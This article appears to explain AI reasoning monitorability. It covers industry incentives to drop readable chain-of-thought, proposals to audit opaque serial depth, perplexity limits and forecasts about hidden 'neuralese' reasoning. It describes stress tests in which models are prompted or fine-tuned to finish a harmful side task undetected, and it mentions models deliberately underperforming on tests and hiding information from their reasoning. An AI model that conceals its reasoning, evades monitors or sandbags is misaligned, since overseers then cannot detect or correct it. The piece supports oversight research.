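Suppose two companies compete, and each must decide whether to keep its models' reasoning readable. Doing so gains the company 3 units, through easier debugging and fewer accidents, and gains its rival 2 units, because an accident at one company would damage the whole industry. But it also makes the company's models slower or less capable, which loses the company 4 units. OpenAI calls this kind of loss a "monitorability tax". The table shows each company's net gain.

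| | Company B keeps readable reasoning | Company B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A keeps readable reasoning** | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 1, B gains 2 |
| **Company A drops it** | A gains 2, B loses 1 | Both get 0 |

A is one unit better off if it drops readable reasoning, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and get nothing, although each would have gained one unit if both had kept it. A binding agreement would solve this collective-action problem.

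The size of the cost determines what kind of solution could work. If readable reasoning cost only 2 units, each company would keep it out of self-interest, without an agreement. At 6 units, each company would lose even if both kept it (3 + 2 − 6 = −1), so neither would want an agreement. Readable reasoning might still be worth preserving for everyone else's sake, but only a government could make the companies keep it. If companies in another country could ignore the rule, the government would probably need an international agreement too.

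Present measurements suggest that developers lose little by avoiding heavily recurrent designs, which may be why no company has openly adopted one. A breakthrough could change that quickly. Companies can also start a race over a design that they only suspect a competitor of using. When the reports about Astra's design appeared, Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", and *How concerned should we be* reports that several researchers feared OpenAI had already started one.

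OpenAI's research leaders agreed in a statement of 9 October that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI" (quoted in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). They were replying to Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three dismissed safety researchers, who had been pushing for such commitments. The three believe that OpenAI fired them over this work. OpenAI denies it and says that they broke its policies on sensitive information.

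### How would anyone know?

An agreement to keep reasoning readable would achieve little if companies could break it in secret, and they treat their architectures as trade secrets. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies report the opaque serial depth of their leading models and that outside evaluators verify the figures without needing to see the designs. The evaluators could interview employees, who would also have a protected way to flag false figures.

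The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes the company never releases. Redwood Research wants prototypes included partly because a company can more easily abandon a design with unreadable reasoning early on.

Measuring depth alone would miss a great deal, because depth doesn't change when a model learns to skip steps it used to write, and it could increase only slightly if agents communicated in hidden states by sharing parts of their key-value caches. Redwood Research therefore suggests comparing a model's ability without written reasoning to its overall ability, either in addition to measuring depth or instead of it. Suppose that in past models, every 10-point rise in the overall score came with an 8-point rise in the score without written reasoning. If a new design raises the overall score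 by 10 points and the score without written reasoning by 20, it has disproportionately improved silent reasoning.

Under the proposal, researchers would also stress-test a model by giving it an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then measuring how often it completes the side task without a monitor catching it. They would start by simply telling the model not to get caught, then improve the prompt, then fine-tune the model to be stealthier, in case it is deliberately doing badly on the test. Outside experts would review the unredacted results about every six months and run their own experiments. Each company would also publish its policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning, ideally with the rough share of its research computation and staff devoted to them.

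This is a demanding list, and companies have so far opened up in other areas. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report from October, describes a deal that gives METR's staff "employee-like access" at Anthropic. Anthropic wants its employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures, where it considers the risk of a leak too high. That exception covers the information an agreement on readable reasoning would need most.

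OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will check several claims, including that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to cut a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

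### A common limit

Pachocki made a more ambitious proposal on 22 November. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that he wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. They would define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

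As a first step, OpenAI published its own log-perplexity figures for code it had kept out of training. The last column converts them into the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to resolve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
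| Range where OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Limiting how low a model's perplexity can go would help preserve written reasoning, because lower perplexity goes with better silent reasoning, one of the main causes of declining monitorability. Developers could still make models more capable through longer written reasoning, which overseers can read and which doesn't lower perplexity. The limit's main weakness is that training after pretraining could teach a model to skip written steps without changing the base model's measured perplexity.

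Developers also use different test data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Exame stresses that no agreement or rule is in force, and that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the limit Pachocki wants. Altman hopes the field can agree on common limits, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, thanks the company for the data and says this is more than Anthropic has shared.

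Companies that come to depend on written reasoning may put too little effort into reading hidden states, and then have no alternative when text stops being informative. Pachocki hopes to train monitors that can directly access a network's internals as well as its chain of thought. He also expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI can progress, which assumes that developers will slow down when they lose that confidence.

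### What forecasters count as the end of text

Korbak gave two reasons for optimism about monitoring chains of thought in a November 2025 talk, summarised in Korbak (2025), *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. Transformers had to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and models struggled to keep information out of that reasoning even when told to. The second reason has weakened, because less than a year later Astra could follow most instructions about what to leave out. The first, which depends on the architecture, has held up better, and most forecasts are about when it will stop being true.

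The most precise definition of primarily using text comes from *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts and memories?* An AI meets it if it performs at least a million serial operations in total while producing an answer and stays within Fabien Roger's limit of 100,000 serial operations without readable text.

Roger counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications. A standard layer has four, so the 64-layer model in the earlier example has 256 per forward pass, about 0.26% of Roger's limit of 100,000. It would take 391 passes without text to cross that limit. Opaque serial depth, the measure that Google DeepMind's researchers proposed, also counts the many small additions inside each multiplication, so it comes to 5,504 for the same model in Sheffield and colleagues' approximation. On that measure, Roger's limit is equivalent to about 2.2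 million for this model, and comparing 5,504 directly with 100,000 would wrongly suggest that the model was more than 5% of the way there.

Roger estimates that a human brain would need 100 seconds to do 100,000 operations in a row, so the limit allows a lot of silent planning. A stricter version of the definition lowers the limit to 10,000, which the same model would exceed on its fortieth pass.

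At 256 operations per token, a model has to write about 3,900 tokens to meet the condition of a million operations in total. If training for brevity let it reach the same answers in 500 tokens, it would no longer "primarily use text", even though its architecture hadn't changed and it had no hidden loops.

Roger's question is about the first publicly announced AI that speeds up progress in AI capabilities thirtyfold, whenever that arrives. On Manifold's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, a prediction market that uses mostly play money, the probability that this AI will meet both conditions fell from 56% on 19 May to 47% on 18 December 2025. Only ten people had traded, so the fall may reflect one or two opinions.

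Other forecasts set very different thresholds:

- Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?* requires only that the leading model process a hidden state with the same weights at least twice before it writes a token. On 19 April 2026, traders gave this a 39% chance by January 2027, 57% by January 2028 and 65% by January 2029.
- Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* requires a leading model whose design lets hidden states pass through part of the network an arbitrary number of times without becoming tokens. On 14 December 2025, the chances were 38% by January 2027, 54% by January 2028 and 87% by January 2030.
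- Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* depends mainly on whether people can follow the model's thinking. On 1 February 2026, traders gave a 70% chance that they would be unable to by the end of 2030.
- Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) had an estimate of 1 December 2027 from 49 forecasters on 15 November 2025. Metaculus' figure in August, from 13 forecasters, had been 19 June 2027, with the middle half of the forecasts running from September 2026 to September 2028.

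The four definitions that are specific enough to apply give conflicting verdicts on the same designs. The table uses the 64-layer model again.

| Design | More than 100,000 operations without text, or under a million in total (Roger) | Same weights reused on a hidden state | Arbitrary number of hidden passes | People can't follow the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network looped four times per token | No, about 1,000 | Yes | Only if the number of loops is open-ended | No, if the text stays clear |
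| 2,000 hidden steps in the style of Coconut | Yes, about 512,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone decodes them |
| 128 private symbols, then a long reply in words | No, about 33,000 | Probably not | No | Yes |
| A 500-token answer with no separate reasoning | Yes, only 128,000 in total | No | No | Unclear |

All these probabilities predate Astra's release. If The Information's report about looping is correct and Astra counts as the leading model, the event in the first Manifold question above has already happened. Roger's limit is still far away, because a model as deep as Pachocki describes would have to write a token long before it reached 100,000 operations.

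*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a more abrupt change. In March 2027, a fictional American company gives its models a hidden-state memory with far more capacity than text, and its staff gradually lose the ability to read what the models are thinking. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept, in a passage quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English. They say this would make misalignment much easier to notice and their story "importantly different and more optimistic".
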